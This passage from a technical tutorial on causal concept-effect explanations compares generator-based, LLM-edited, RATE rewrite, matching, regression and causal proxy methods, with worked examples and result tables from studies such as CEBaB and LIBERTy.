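Dec-CaCE is close to the true effect for the bars and pasted objects, while EncDec-CaCE often recovers only about half of the effect, and almost none of it for the bars at 99/50. On a fourth dataset, handwritten digits in 13 colours, both estimators are within 0.005 of the true effect.

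EncDec-CaCE looks better on the faces, but the reference there is itself an estimate from StarGAN, another image generator, because nobody can change the hair colour in a photograph exactly. Goyal and colleagues calculated it in the same way as EncDec-CaCE, by comparing each real photograph with a generated one. The two estimates may agree partly because both contain the errors of that comparison.

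### Comparing a real image with a generated one

A decoded image is rarely an exact copy of the original, and the classifier may react to the difference. Suppose that in the bicycle and car example the decoder blurs bicycles, so that every generated photograph with a bicycle scores 0.15 less than it should. EncDec-CaCE then gives:

| Real photograph | Share | Score with car | Score without car | Difference |
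|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle and car | 45% | 0.95 (real) | 0.75 (generated) | 0.20 |
| Bicycle only | 5% | 0.80 (generated) | 0.90 (real) | −0.10 |
| Car only | 5% | 0.10 (real) | 0.05 (generated) | 0.05 |
| Neither | 45% | 0.10 (generated) | 0.05 (real) | 0.05 |

The average is 0.11, more than twice the true effect of 0.05. The blur doesn't cancel out, because most bicycles are in photographs with cars. Decoding each z twice, once with the original concept value and once with the flipped one, would blur both images, and every difference would be 0.05.

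However, this kind of blur can't explain the low estimate for the bars at 99/1. The conditional expectation score there was 1.00, so almost every real red bar scored 1 for "horizontal" and almost every real green bar scored 0. Scores can't go beyond these limits, so using real images instead of reconstructions could only have raised the estimate. The problem must be in the flipped images, which changed the score by 0.30 on average, whereas repainting the real bars changed it by 0.58.

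Goyal and colleagues don't explain this shortfall. The decoder can evidently change a bar's colour, since it gave an accurate 0.59 with random latent vectors. Perhaps the z of a real red bar still contains information about redness that the flipped label doesn't fully override.

### What the generator inherits from its training data

A generator trained on confounded photographs can inherit their confounding. To see how much this matters, imagine a generator that has learned its training data perfectly. The images it makes for a given concept value and class then have the same distribution as the real images with those labels. Averaging over z gives E[f(x) | C = c, L = l], so

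Dec-CaCE = Σ_l ( E[f(x) | C = 1, L = l] − E[f(x) | C = 0, L = l] ) · P(L = l)

This is back-door adjustment with the class as the adjustment set. If the generator didn't receive the class label, the result would be the conditional expectation score.

A perfect generator of this kind therefore needs the same assumption as the adjustment that Goyal and colleagues wanted to avoid. With bicycles as the class, it would give the correct effect of cars, 0.05. If the classifier also responded to unlabelled roads, as in the earlier example, it would give 0.10, just as adjusting for bicycles did. The datasets of bars and pasted objects don't test this weakness, because the researchers built them so that the concept was correlated only with the class. Blonde hair may be correlated with make-up or age, so StarGAN could have the same problem.

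A generator is still useful when some combinations are rare. At 99/1, only one vertical bar in a hundred is red, so ordinary adjustment would depend on very few images. The generator can combine what it has learned about red bars and vertical bars separately. How well this works depends on the network. For the coloured digits, estimates from a generator with a convolutional encoder, a design suited to images, were 8% to 49% closer to the true effects than those from a simpler generator.

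The method also requires labelled concepts. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O’Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by training a generator to find factors that influence the classifier, but people then have to work out what each factor means.

### Editing text with a language model

For text, Gat and colleagues replace the specially trained generator with a general language model and put their causal assumptions into the prompt:

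1. Draw a causal graph of the concepts and use it to find the confounders.
2. Tell the language model to change the concept and keep the confounders fixed, along with the mediators if the aim is a direct effect.
3. Generate several versions.
4. Run the explained model on each version, average the outputs and subtract the output for the original text.

Their example is a message from a patient with a bad cough, a sore throat and a weakened sense of taste. In their graph, one disease causes both coughing and loss of taste, so loss of taste is a confounder. Coughing can also make the throat sore, so the sore throat is a mediator. For the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other two symptoms. For the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat.

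With the second prompt, one version of the message still described painful swallowing, while another described only slight soreness. Either could happen, so the estimated total effect depends on how often GPT-4 generates each one, which may not match how often coughs really cause sore throats. Gat and colleagues suggest weighting the versions by the true probability, but this requires knowing that probability. Toker and colleagues attribute the poor results of edits on their data to a similar problem, which is that the edits reflect assumptions built into the language model instead of the equations underlying the texts.

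Gat and colleagues tested three editors on the restaurant reviews in *CEBaB*. The table shows the editors' average errors, measured against human edits, over 24 concept changes and five explained models.

| Editor | One version | Ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with instructions only | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |

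T5 is much smaller than ChatGPT, but it learned from edits by the same group of crowdworkers who wrote the standard, so its lead may partly reflect their editing style.

Averaging ten versions reduced the errors by only 7% to 14%. If the errors had come entirely from random differences between versions, averaging would have reduced them by about two-thirds. Some of the remaining error comes from the standard, which is a single human edit. The rest comes from patterns that the editor repeats in every version.

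### How an imperfect edit biases the estimate

Let x(c′) be the perfect counterfactual for a text x, and let x̃ be the edit that we actually have. The measured difference has two parts:

f(x̃) − f(x) = [f(x(c′)) − f(x)] + [f(x̃) − f(x(c′))]

The first part is the effect we want. The second is the model's response to everything that the editor changed by mistake. If the model responds roughly linearly, the average error is

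bias = Σ_j β_j · Δ_j

where Δ_j is the average accidental change in property j and β_j is the change in output per unit of that property. Suppose an editor who makes a diner complain about the service also adds 20 words to each review, and a rating model takes off 0.01 stars per word. The edits will then overstate the harm done by bad service by 0.2 stars, however many reviews we use. If the model ignored length, the extra words would do no harm.

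*VoirDire* (2026), which studies language models as judges, divides the difference between a judge's scores for a text and its rewrite into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being evaluated, other unintended changes, and noise in the judge. Accidental changes to the quality being evaluated are a particular problem, because the judge is supposed to respond to them.

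Some of the bias cancels when edits go in both directions. Let p be the share of texts that have the concept. Let e₁ be the average change in output that accidental changes cause when the editor removes the concept, and e₀ the same when the editor adds it. Then

bias = (1 − p) · e₀ − p · e₁

This is zero if half of the texts have the concept and both kinds of edit cause the same accidental change. It is not zero if, for example, the texts with the concept contain more spelling mistakes for the editor to correct.

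### Rewriting the rewrite

Reber and colleagues demonstrate this problem on a reward model, using film reviews. They chose a concept that should have no effect, whether the review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. When they asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, it also corrected the typos. The table shows the rewards for two reviews.

| Original review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
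|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, typos in 30% of words | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the first original with its rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points. The researchers' method, RATE, corrects this estimate by having GPT-4o change the opening back and then comparing the two rewrites. Neither rewrite has typos, and the difference in reward is zero. For the second review, the difference is −0.1. Over the whole dataset, the estimates from single rewrites became more negative as the researchers added typos, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero.

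To see when the errors cancel, write V for the properties that the rewriter always leaves alone and A for those that it may change by accident. Reber and colleagues make two assumptions:

- The values of A after a rewrite have the same distribution whether the rewriter adds or removes the concept.
- The reward is a sum, r(C, V) + s(A), so the accidental changes don't interact with the concept or with V.

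Write A′ for the accidental properties after the first rewrite and A″ for those after the second. For a text that originally has the concept, the expected difference is

r(1, V) + E[s(A″)] − r(0, V) − E[s(A′)] = r(1, V) − r(0, V)

The two averages of s cancel because A′ and A″ have the same distribution. The rewriter doesn't have to make the same mistake each time or restore the original wording. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as conditions under which RATE works and do not claim they always hold.

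The first assumption fails when the rewriter associates the concept with something else. If "more helpful" rewrites contain formatting that adds 0.3 points of reward, and "less helpful" ones contain formatting that adds 0.1, RATE overstates the effect of helpfulness by 0.2. RATE can remove the effect of mistakes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as correcting typos, but not confounding that the rewriter introduces.

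If the second assumption fails, RATE measures the effect for the wrong kind of text. Suppose helpfulness adds 0.5 points to a clean text but only 0.2 to a text full of typos. If half the texts have typos, the average effect is 0.35, but RATE would give 0.5 because it compares only clean texts.

Examples from a dataset of chatbot responses show RATE helping in one case and failing in another. In the first, the original response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o was supposed to make the response more positive, but it answered the user's question instead. The reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108, an apparent effect of 0.031. The second rewrite was more negative but kept the answer, and its reward was 0.094. RATE compares the two rewrites, so its estimate of 0.014 excludes the benefit of having answered.

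In the second, the original was labeled "negative" but called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup. The positive rewrite hardly changed the reward, but the second rewrite, back to negative, added a complaint that was not in the original. It called the soup a "disappointing example", and the reward fell from 0.102 to 0.051. RATE gives an effect of 0.052, compared with 0.002 from the single rewrite. Reber and colleagues found similar problems with neutral questions, which have no clear sentiment to reverse, and they check the rewrites by eye for such cases.

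They also estimated the effect of a review's length on a sentiment classifier's output, which should be close to zero. They varied the mix of about 9,000 reviews until every long review was positive and every short one negative. Simply comparing long and short reviews gave estimates that changed greatly with the mix. Estimates from single rewrites were small but became more negative as the mix changed, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero.

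The choice of method also matters for reward models in actual use. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

### Changes that any rewording would cause

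Even an edit that changes only the intended words alters the text's wording as well as the concept. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer on 14.1%.

This doesn't prove that gender had no effect. Paraphrasing a sentence may alter more words than swapping "he" for "she", and Yang and colleagues found that heavier paraphrasing changes more answers. When they increased the share of altered tokens (words or parts of words) from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question about patient care rose from 6% to 14%.

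For their main tests, they therefore matched each paraphrase to the size of the edit. They used 100 patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models. The edits swapped or removed the patient's gender, added expressions of uncertainty, or made the language more colourful. An edit caused a significantly larger change than its matched paraphrase in only 5 of 120 comparisons, all involving colourful language and the smaller model. An effect could still exist in the other cases, since the sample was small and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning.

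Repeating a question measures the randomness in the model's answers but not its sensitivity to wording, so it is not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the effect of the edit exceeded the random variation, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

Random effects of wording increase the share of changed answers but tend to cancel in a signed average such as CaCE. Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, divided equally between men and women. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that the model Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" by about 0.5. But the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases, because the log-odds were usually too far from zero for a shift of 0.5 to change the answer.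 Half of the swaps were from male to female and half from female to male, so any shift that swapping words caused equally in both directions would also have cancelled in the average.

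## Estimating the effect by matching

Editing a text to change one concept may accidentally change other things. Matching avoids editing by looking for an existing input with the other value of the concept. For example, to estimate the effect of good service on a predicted star rating, we can compare the predicted rating of a review that complains about the waiter with those of real reviews that praise the service but give the same opinions of the food, ambiance and noise.

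### The procedure

1. Take an input x and choose a new value c′ for the concept.
2. Search a pool of inputs that have the value c′ for those with the same adjustment concepts as x.
3. Rank them by similarity to x and keep the best K, written m₁(x) to m_K(x).
4. Run the explained model on these matches, average the outputs and subtract the output for x.
5. Repeat this for many inputs and average the results.

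Steps 1 to 4 estimate the individual effect:

ICaCE(x, c′) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k f(m_k(x)) − f(x)

Step 5 gives the average effect. Inputs that already have the value c′ need matches that have the old value, and the sign of their differences is reversed. A review that doesn't mention the service needs two matches, one with good service and one with bad.

In the bicycle and car example, a pool of 1,000 photographs would contain 450 with both objects, 50 with only a bicycle, 50 with only a car and 450 with neither. A photograph with both scores 0.95, and its match, which has only a bicycle, scores 0.90. A photograph with neither scores 0.05, and its match, which has only a car, scores 0.10. The scores in every matched pair differ by 0.05, the true effect of cars. If we ignore bicycles and match a photograph that has a car with any photograph that doesn't, the average difference is 0.73, the same as the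 conditional expectation score.

Exact matching is back-door adjustment done one input at a time, so it needs the same assumptions. It also makes poor overlap easy to see. The 50 photographs with only a bicycle have to serve as matches for all 450 with both objects, so each is used about nine times, and anything unusual about one affects all of its comparisons.

### What wrong labels do

Matching on bicycles requires knowing which photographs contain a bicycle. Suppose the bicycle labels are wrong 10% of the time, whether or not there is a car. The table shows what each labelled group would contain.

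| Bicycle label | Car | Really has a bicycle | Really has none | Share with a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 405 | 5 | 98.8% |
| Yes | No | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| No | Yes | 45 | 45 | 50% |
| No | No | 5 | 405 | 1.2% |

Among photographs labelled "bicycle", 98.8% of those with a car really have a bicycle, compared with 50% of those without. The gap is the same size among photographs labelled "no bicycle". The estimate is therefore

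0.05 + 0.85 × (0.988 − 0.500) = 0.46

This is nine times the true effect, even though 90% of the labels are correct. The error is so large because only 50 photographs have a bicycle and no car, and 45 of the 450 photographs with neither object are mislabelled as having a bicycle. With 5% of the labels wrong, the estimate would be 0.32, and with 1% wrong it would still be 0.12. Correcting the labels of the photographs we want to explain, but not those in the pool, would only reduce the estimate from 0.46 to 0.43.

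Matching on the faulty labels still gives a better estimate than ignoring bicycles, which gave 0.73. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) shows that adjusting for a badly measured confounder reduces bias in many realistic settings but doesn't remove it. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (2017) reports a similar pattern for text classifiers. With perfect confounder labels, back-door adjustment raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.79 to 0.85, and the benefit shrank as the researchers added errors to the labels.

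Label errors are common because a second model usually predicts the concepts. The concept classifiers that Toker and colleagues trained for the *LIBERTy* data were right 96% of the time for the violence interviews, 94% for the job statements and 90% for the medical posts. A medical post has seven symptoms, so matching on the other six requires six correct predictions. If the errors are independent, nearly half of the posts have at least one of those six wrong. The bias would be smaller than in the car example if the symptoms are less strongly correlated.

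### Exact values, propensity scores and embeddings

Abraham and colleagues introduced exact concept matching as a simple baseline for *CEBaB*. The method predicts the four aspect labels of each review and picks a random review with the required combination of labels. Four aspects with three values each give 81 combinations, so some may be missing from a pool of a few hundred reviews. Toker and colleagues accept one mismatch when no exact match exists. They also test a softer version that uses the classifier's uncertainty by comparing the predicted probabilities of all the concept values.

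A propensity score replaces the list of adjustment concepts with one number, the probability that an input with those concepts has the value c′. In the car example, the score for a car is 0.9 with a bicycle and 0.1 without, so matching on the score is the same as matching on bicycles. With many adjustment concepts, matching on one number is much easier than matching on an exact combination.

The method breaks down when the score comes from the whole text, because the text reveals the concept itself. A review that praises the waiter gets a probability of good service near 1, and one that complains gets a probability near 0. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. If R is the lowest error rate with which any classifier could predict the concept from a given representation of the text, then

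share of texts with a score between α and 1 − α ≤ R / α

Each text in this range has at least an α chance of being misclassified, so the range contains at most a fraction R / α of the texts. If the concept is predictable with 1% error, at most 10% of the texts have scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

For a review that reports bad service, the good-service review with the nearest score is then probably one whose praise of the service is faint or ambiguous. That has little to do with whether the two reviews agree about the food.

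Neubrander and colleagues suggest hiding the words that define the concept before computing the representation. This suits concepts that depend on a known list of words, such as "loved" and "hated", but not concepts like bad service, which a review can convey by describing a forty-minute wait for the bill. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* instead removes information about the concept from the text's embedding. Neubrander and colleagues point out that such methods risk removing confounders too, because confounders also predict the concept. For example, removing everything that predicts cars from a representation of the photographs would also remove information about the bicycles.

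Another option is to compare the texts' embeddings directly and choose the match with the highest cosine similarity. This needs no labels for the adjustment concepts, but a general embedding reflects all kinds of similarity. Two reviews that both mention lobster may be close together even if one reviewer loved the ambiance and the other hated it. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) found that text matching was the least robust of the methods it compared when the number of confounding features increased.

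### An embedding trained for matching

Gat and colleagues train an embedding so that texts are close together when they are suitable for comparison. They start with a causal graph and collect four sets of texts for each training review. Suppose the review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, and we want to know the effect of good service.

| Set | Example | Where the texts come from |
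|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | The same review with a friendly waiter | ChatGPT edits the service |
| Valid matches | Another review that likes the food, service and atmosphere | Training reviews with the same adjustment concepts |
| Misspecified counterfactuals | The same review, still with a rude waiter, but without the decor | ChatGPT edits the wrong concept |
| Misspecified matches | A review complaining about bland food and loud noise | Training reviews with different adjustment concepts |

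A contrastive loss then pulls some texts towards the original review x and pushes others away. For a text a that should be closer to x than a text b, with s for the cosine similarity, it is

loss = −log [ exp(s(x, a)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, a)/τ) + exp(s(x, b)/τ) ) ]

The constant τ, here 0.1, sets how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity. If s is 0.8 for a and 0.6 for b, the loss is 0.13. If the similarities are swapped, it is 2.13.

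Training draws one text from each set and adds up six such losses, one for each pair of sets. Together they push the embedding towards this order, from most to least similar:

counterfactual > valid match > misspecified counterfactual > misspecified match

A general embedding is most likely to fail in the middle of this order. An edit of the wrong concept shares nearly all its words with the original, so it looks like an excellent match, but it differs in a confounder. Training makes the embedding rank a differently worded review with the right concepts above such an edit. These misspecified counterfactuals still rank above misspecified matches because they share the original's style.

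The language model is needed only during training. Each concept needs its own embedding, but the same matches can then be used to explain any number of models.

### Results on restaurant reviews

Gat and colleagues tested these methods on 24 concept changes, six for each of the four aspects in *CEBaB*. They explained five models that predict star ratings: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2. The pool held about 730 original reviews. They compared the estimates with the effects measured with human edits. The table gives the three distances for a single match, their average, and the same average for ten matches.

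| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Average, one match | Average, ten matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review with the new value | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity score from the text | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Exact concept values | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| General embedding (RoBERTa) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| General sentence embedding | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
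| Sentence embedding fine-tuned on star ratings | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Causal embedding | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Causal embedding, human edits added to the pool | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.09 | not reported |
| Best generated edits (T5) | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The causal embedding was the best way to search the ordinary pool, but generated edits were much more accurate, with errors of 0.28 to 0.32 for the three editors. The propensity score did slightly worse than choosing at random, as we might expect if it tends to select reviews with ambiguous praise.

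These are errors in individual effects. Even a valid match is a different diner's review of a different meal, so it may be a poor substitute for a particular counterfactual but still contribute to an accurate average.

When the researchers added the human edits to the pool, the causal embedding's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Most of its error in the ordinary pool therefore came from the lack of a good match, not from a failure to recognize one. The lower error can't be fairly compared with that of generated edits, because the added texts include the ones that define the correct answer, and finding the right one gives an error of exactly zero. If a wrong choice produces as much error as a match from the ordinary pool, the embedding found the right text about five times in six.

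How much the elaborate training matters also depends on what is in the pool. When Gat and colleagues left individual sets of texts out of training, the error in the ordinary pool hardly changed. It stayed at 0.52 even without any generated edits, and replacing the human concept labels with ChatGPT's did not increase it. When they added misspecified counterfactuals to the pool, the full method's error rose to 0.58, compared with 0.70 for an embedding trained without such texts. That simpler embedding was better at finding the human edits, with an error of 0.04 instead of 0.09. The full training mainly protects against misleading near-copies, which are unlikely in a pool of original reviews.

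In another test, Gat and colleagues built a pool with no valid matches. The models being explained detected whether a tweet supports or opposes its subject, and the concepts included the writer's age, gender and job. For a tweet about feminism, the pool contained only tweets about other subjects, such as climate change. These weren't valid matches because the subject influences the stance and belongs in the adjustment set. Averaged over one and ten matches, the causal embedding's error was 0.59, only 10% below the 0.66 for random matches. The reduction was smaller than the 18% on the restaurant reviews because a better similarity measure can't make up for valid matches missing from the pool.

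### How many matches to average

Averaging over ten matches instead of one reduced the error even when the matches were chosen at random, because chance differences in style and detail partly cancel, as they do when averaging over several edits of one text. Averaging over ten random reviews gave an error of 0.54, almost as low as the 0.52 from the single best match using the causal embedding.

But each additional match is less similar to the original, so a large K brings back the confounding that matching was supposed to remove. In the pool of 1,000 photographs, only 50 have a bicycle and no car. For a photograph with both objects, the estimated effect of the car is correct if we use only these as matches. With 100 matches, half have no bicycle. The average score of all 100 is 0.475, so the estimate becomes 0.95 − 0.475 = 0.475. With all 500 photographs that lack a car, the estimate is 0.815.

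Gat and colleagues observed this trade-off when explaining DistilBERT. With the causal embedding, the L2 error fell until about 20 matches, then rose, and at about 100 it was back to its single-match level. The errors of the other methods rose more gradually after their lowest point because those methods rank candidates less well, so their later matches are not much worse than their early ones. The best K depends on how many good matches the pool contains, which varies by input.

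### Speed

Gat and colleagues report that matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits. Matching with the causal embedding took 0.03 seconds to explain one review, while generating edits took 0.84 seconds with T5 and about 2.5 with ChatGPT. For 100 reviews, the times were 0.27, 84 and about 250 seconds. T5's time for 100 reviews is exactly 100 times its time for one, which suggests that T5 processed the reviews one after another while the matching method processed them together. Running T5 in batches would narrow the gap.

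The figures also exclude training the embedding. Matching is therefore most useful when someone needs many explanations or an immediate one. An analyst can run the model being explained on the pool once and reuse the outputs for every later input, whereas each new edit has to be written and scored.

### When fine-tuned embeddings help

Fine-tuning the sentence embedding to predict star ratings made matching no better than chance on the restaurant reviews. But Toker and colleagues got the best matches on the *LIBERTy* data with a fine-tuned embedding. They trained DeBERTa to predict the outcome, such as an applicant's quality, and averaged three matches. This method's average error was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the next best method, which matched on predicted concept probabilities.

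We have good reason to expect such an embedding to fail. Suppose a review's rating is 1 star, plus 2 if the food is good and 2 if the service is good. A review with good food and bad service gets 3 stars, and with bad food it would get 1. If we match it to a review with bad food that also has 3 stars, that review has good service, and the estimated effect of the food is 0 instead of −2. Gat and colleagues avoid this error by leaving the rating out of the adjustment set.

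Their results fit this explanation. The fine-tuned embedding had almost the same L2 error as the general sentence embedding but a larger cosine distance, 0.73 against 0.58. Estimates close to zero would produce this pattern, because their direction is mostly noise while their L2 error stays moderate.

The same problem could arise in two of the three *LIBERTy* datasets, the violence interviews and the job statements, where the concepts cause the outcome. In the third, the medical posts, the disease causes the symptoms, so holding the disease fixed would be legitimate. But the fine-tuned embedding performed best on all three, so the direction of causation can't explain its success.

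The fine-tuned embedding also can't have been finding texts with the same predicted outcome, because it would then have estimated no effect every time. When a concept changes in the violence interviews, the output of the DeBERTa model being explained moves by roughly 0.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2, so the effect vectors must have an average length of about 0.4. A method that always answered "no effect" would be wrong by that amount on two of the three distances. Its average error would be at least 0.25, compared with 0.11 for the fine-tuned embedding.

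Its advantage was greatest when the explained model resembled the one that produced the embedding:

| Explained model | Fine-tuned DeBERTa embedding | Predicted concept probabilities | General sentence embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| T5 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Two DeBERTa models trained for the same task probably respond to similar features of a text, so one gives a good indication of which differences affect the other's predictions. The gain over a general embedding is small for Llama and GPT-4o, which had no training on these data. This similarity between models accounts for much of the lead, but not for the failure on restaurant reviews, where three of the explained models had also learned to predict star ratings.

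The difference in results may owe more to the texts. A *LIBERTy* text has over 300 words and includes details of a fictional persona, such as hobbies and family stories. A general embedding may match two nurses because both took up Spanish, while training on the outcome tends to make a model ignore such details. Toker and colleagues likewise credit the success to task-specific representations. The restaurant reviews are short and mostly about the four aspects, so fine-tuning had less irrelevant material to filter out and could more easily blur the differences between aspects that lead to the same rating.

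An embedding fine-tuned on the outcome can still represent the concepts separately, because it contains far more information than the final prediction. If it does, nearby texts will have the same values for the concepts that matter most for the outcome, which is close to what matching requires. How well the embedding preserves the concepts may depend on the network and its training, which differed between the two studies.

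The comparison in *LIBERTy* was also different. Methods there are scored against a total effect, but exact concept matching holds the mediators fixed and so estimates a direct effect, which puts it at a disadvantage. Toker and colleagues did not test the causal embedding, which was the strongest matching method on the restaurant reviews.

Before relying on a fine-tuned embedding, an analyst can check whether a sample of its matches agree with the original inputs on the adjustment concepts. If the matches mostly agree on the predicted outcome instead, the estimated effects will be too small.

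## Estimating the effect with regression and causal proxy models

Matching needs a suitable real input for every comparison, and the pool may not contain one. Another approach is to fit a model that predicts the explained model's output from the concepts, or from a text and a proposed change to it. The estimated effect is the difference between the outputs before and after the change.

### The S-learner

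The simplest version is the S-learner. The S stands for "single", because one regression covers the inputs with the concept and those without it. Abraham and colleagues adapted it to text classifiers:

1. Label the concepts in a collection of inputs and run the explained model on each input.
2. Fit a regression r that predicts the output from the labels.
3. For a new input, predict the concept labels with a second model.
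4. Change the label of the concept under study, keep the other labels z, and subtract one prediction from the other.

The estimate is r(c′, z) − r(c, z). In the bicycle and car example, a regression on the two labels recovers the formula for the score, 0.05 + 0.85 B + 0.05 C. Changing the car label in the regression therefore gives the true effect, 0.05.

Regression does back-door adjustment with a fitted formula instead of a table of group averages, and it adjusts for whatever other labels it includes. If the roads were unlabelled, the estimate would still double to 0.10, and errors in 10% of the bicycle labels would still raise it to 0.46. If the labels include a mediator, the regression holds that fixed too. In the invented job market, a regression on the degree, work experience and their interaction gives an average direct effect of 0.255, while a regression on the degree alone gives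 the total effect, 0.48.

### What a regression without interactions misses

In an earlier example, evening classes raised a hiring model's score by 0.4 for recent graduates and lowered it by 0.4 for senior applicants. A linear regression without interactions has only one coefficient for evening classes. If evening classes are equally common in both groups, that coefficient is zero, and the S-learner estimates an effect of zero for everyone.

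Leaving out an interaction can also distort the average. Suppose a car adds 0.10 to the score when there is a bicycle and nothing otherwise. An ordinary regression averages these two effects, weighting each group by its size times p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group with cars. In the original mix, p is 0.9 with bicycles and 0.1 without, so the weights are equal and the result is 0.05, the correct average. If half of the photographs without bicycles had cars, the result would be

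0.10 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25) = 0.026

The correct average would still be 0.05, because bicycles are as common as before.

Some learners correct such errors. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) calls the S-learner a one-step method because it fits the outcomes and then subtracts its predictions. Doubly robust learners add a second step that combines the regression with propensity scores, and they are unbiased if either the regression or the propensity scores are correct. With correct propensity scores, such a learner would recover the average of 0.05 here despite the faulty regression.

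Predicting outputs well is also different from predicting how they change. *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) notes that many complex factors may predict a patient's outcome while only a few simple ones alter the effect of treatment. A regression can likewise predict star ratings accurately and still miss a small interaction between food and service.

Abraham and colleagues use logistic regression, which adds up contributions to the log-odds, so the estimated effect on the probabilities can vary with their starting values. But two reviews with the same labels always get the same estimate, so the method can distinguish at most 81 kinds of restaurant review, one for each combination of labels. A regression that included every possible interaction between the labels would reproduce the average output for each combination, which amounts to exact matching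 with all the available matches.

### How causal proxy models work

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) replaces the regression with a neural network that takes the text itself as input. This network, the causal proxy model, learns to reproduce the explained model's outputs on real texts. It also learns to predict the explained model's output on a counterfactual text that it isn't given.

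Write q for the proxy and x̃ for an approximate counterfactual of x, with concept C changed to c′. The loss for copying is

L_copy = CE(f(x), q(x))

where CE is the cross-entropy, −Σₖ fₖ log qₖ. It is smallest when the two outputs agree. (Wu and colleagues first soften both sets of probabilities, so that near-certain predictions don't dominate the training.) The explained model f stays fixed throughout.

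The two forms of the proxy differ in how they receive the intervention. The input-based form adds an invented token t to the text, with a different token for each change, such as "service becomes positive". Its counterfactual loss is

L_token = CE(f(x̃), q(x, t))

Suppose a review praises the food but complains about the waiter. The proxy takes as input this review followed by the token for good service, and predicts what the explained model would output for a version of the review with a friendly waiter.

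The hidden-state form reserves part of the proxy's activations for each concept. In the BERT proxy, these are four slices of 192 numbers each, taken from the tenth of twelve layers. Training works by swapping slices:

1. Run the proxy on a source text s, which can be any text where C has the value c′, and save the slice for C.
2. Run the proxy on x, but replace its slice for C with the saved one before the remaining layers finish the calculation.
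3. Compare the result with f(x̃).

In symbols, with H_C for the slice:

L_swap = CE(f(x̃), q(x; H_C ← H_C(s)))

The source text might describe a friendly waiter and bland food. If its service slice also contained information about the food, the swap would make the prediction worse for a review that praises the food. Training therefore pushes information about food out of the service slice. A small additional classifier learns to predict each concept's label from its slice. In both forms, the counterfactual loss has three times the weight of each of the other losses.

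Training either form requires pairs of texts, the concept change in each pair and the explained model's outputs. After training, the input-based proxy needs only the new text and the token for the change. The hidden-state proxy also needs a source text with the desired concept value. Neither needs an edited version of the new text or labels for its other concepts. The estimated effect is the proxy's counterfactual prediction minus the explained model's actual output, which is q(x, t) − f(x) for the input-based form.

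The losses use only the explained model's outputs, but Wu and colleagues started each proxy as a copy of that model, with the same architecture and weights. Someone who can only send queries to a model would have to start from another network, and these experiments don't show how well that would work.

### Results on restaurant reviews

Wu and colleagues tried two sources of training pairs from *CEBaB*. Human edits gave 19,684 pairs, while sampling unedited reviews that matched on all but one concept gave 74,574 pairs from only 1,755 reviews. The table shows the errors for a BERT classifier, measured against human edits of the test reviews.

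| Method | Counterfactual data used | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same average effect for every review | Human edits | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| S-learner | None | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| S-learner | Human edits | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Input-based proxy | Sampled pairs | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Input-based proxy | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Hidden-state proxy | Human edits | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
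| Network with random weights | None | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

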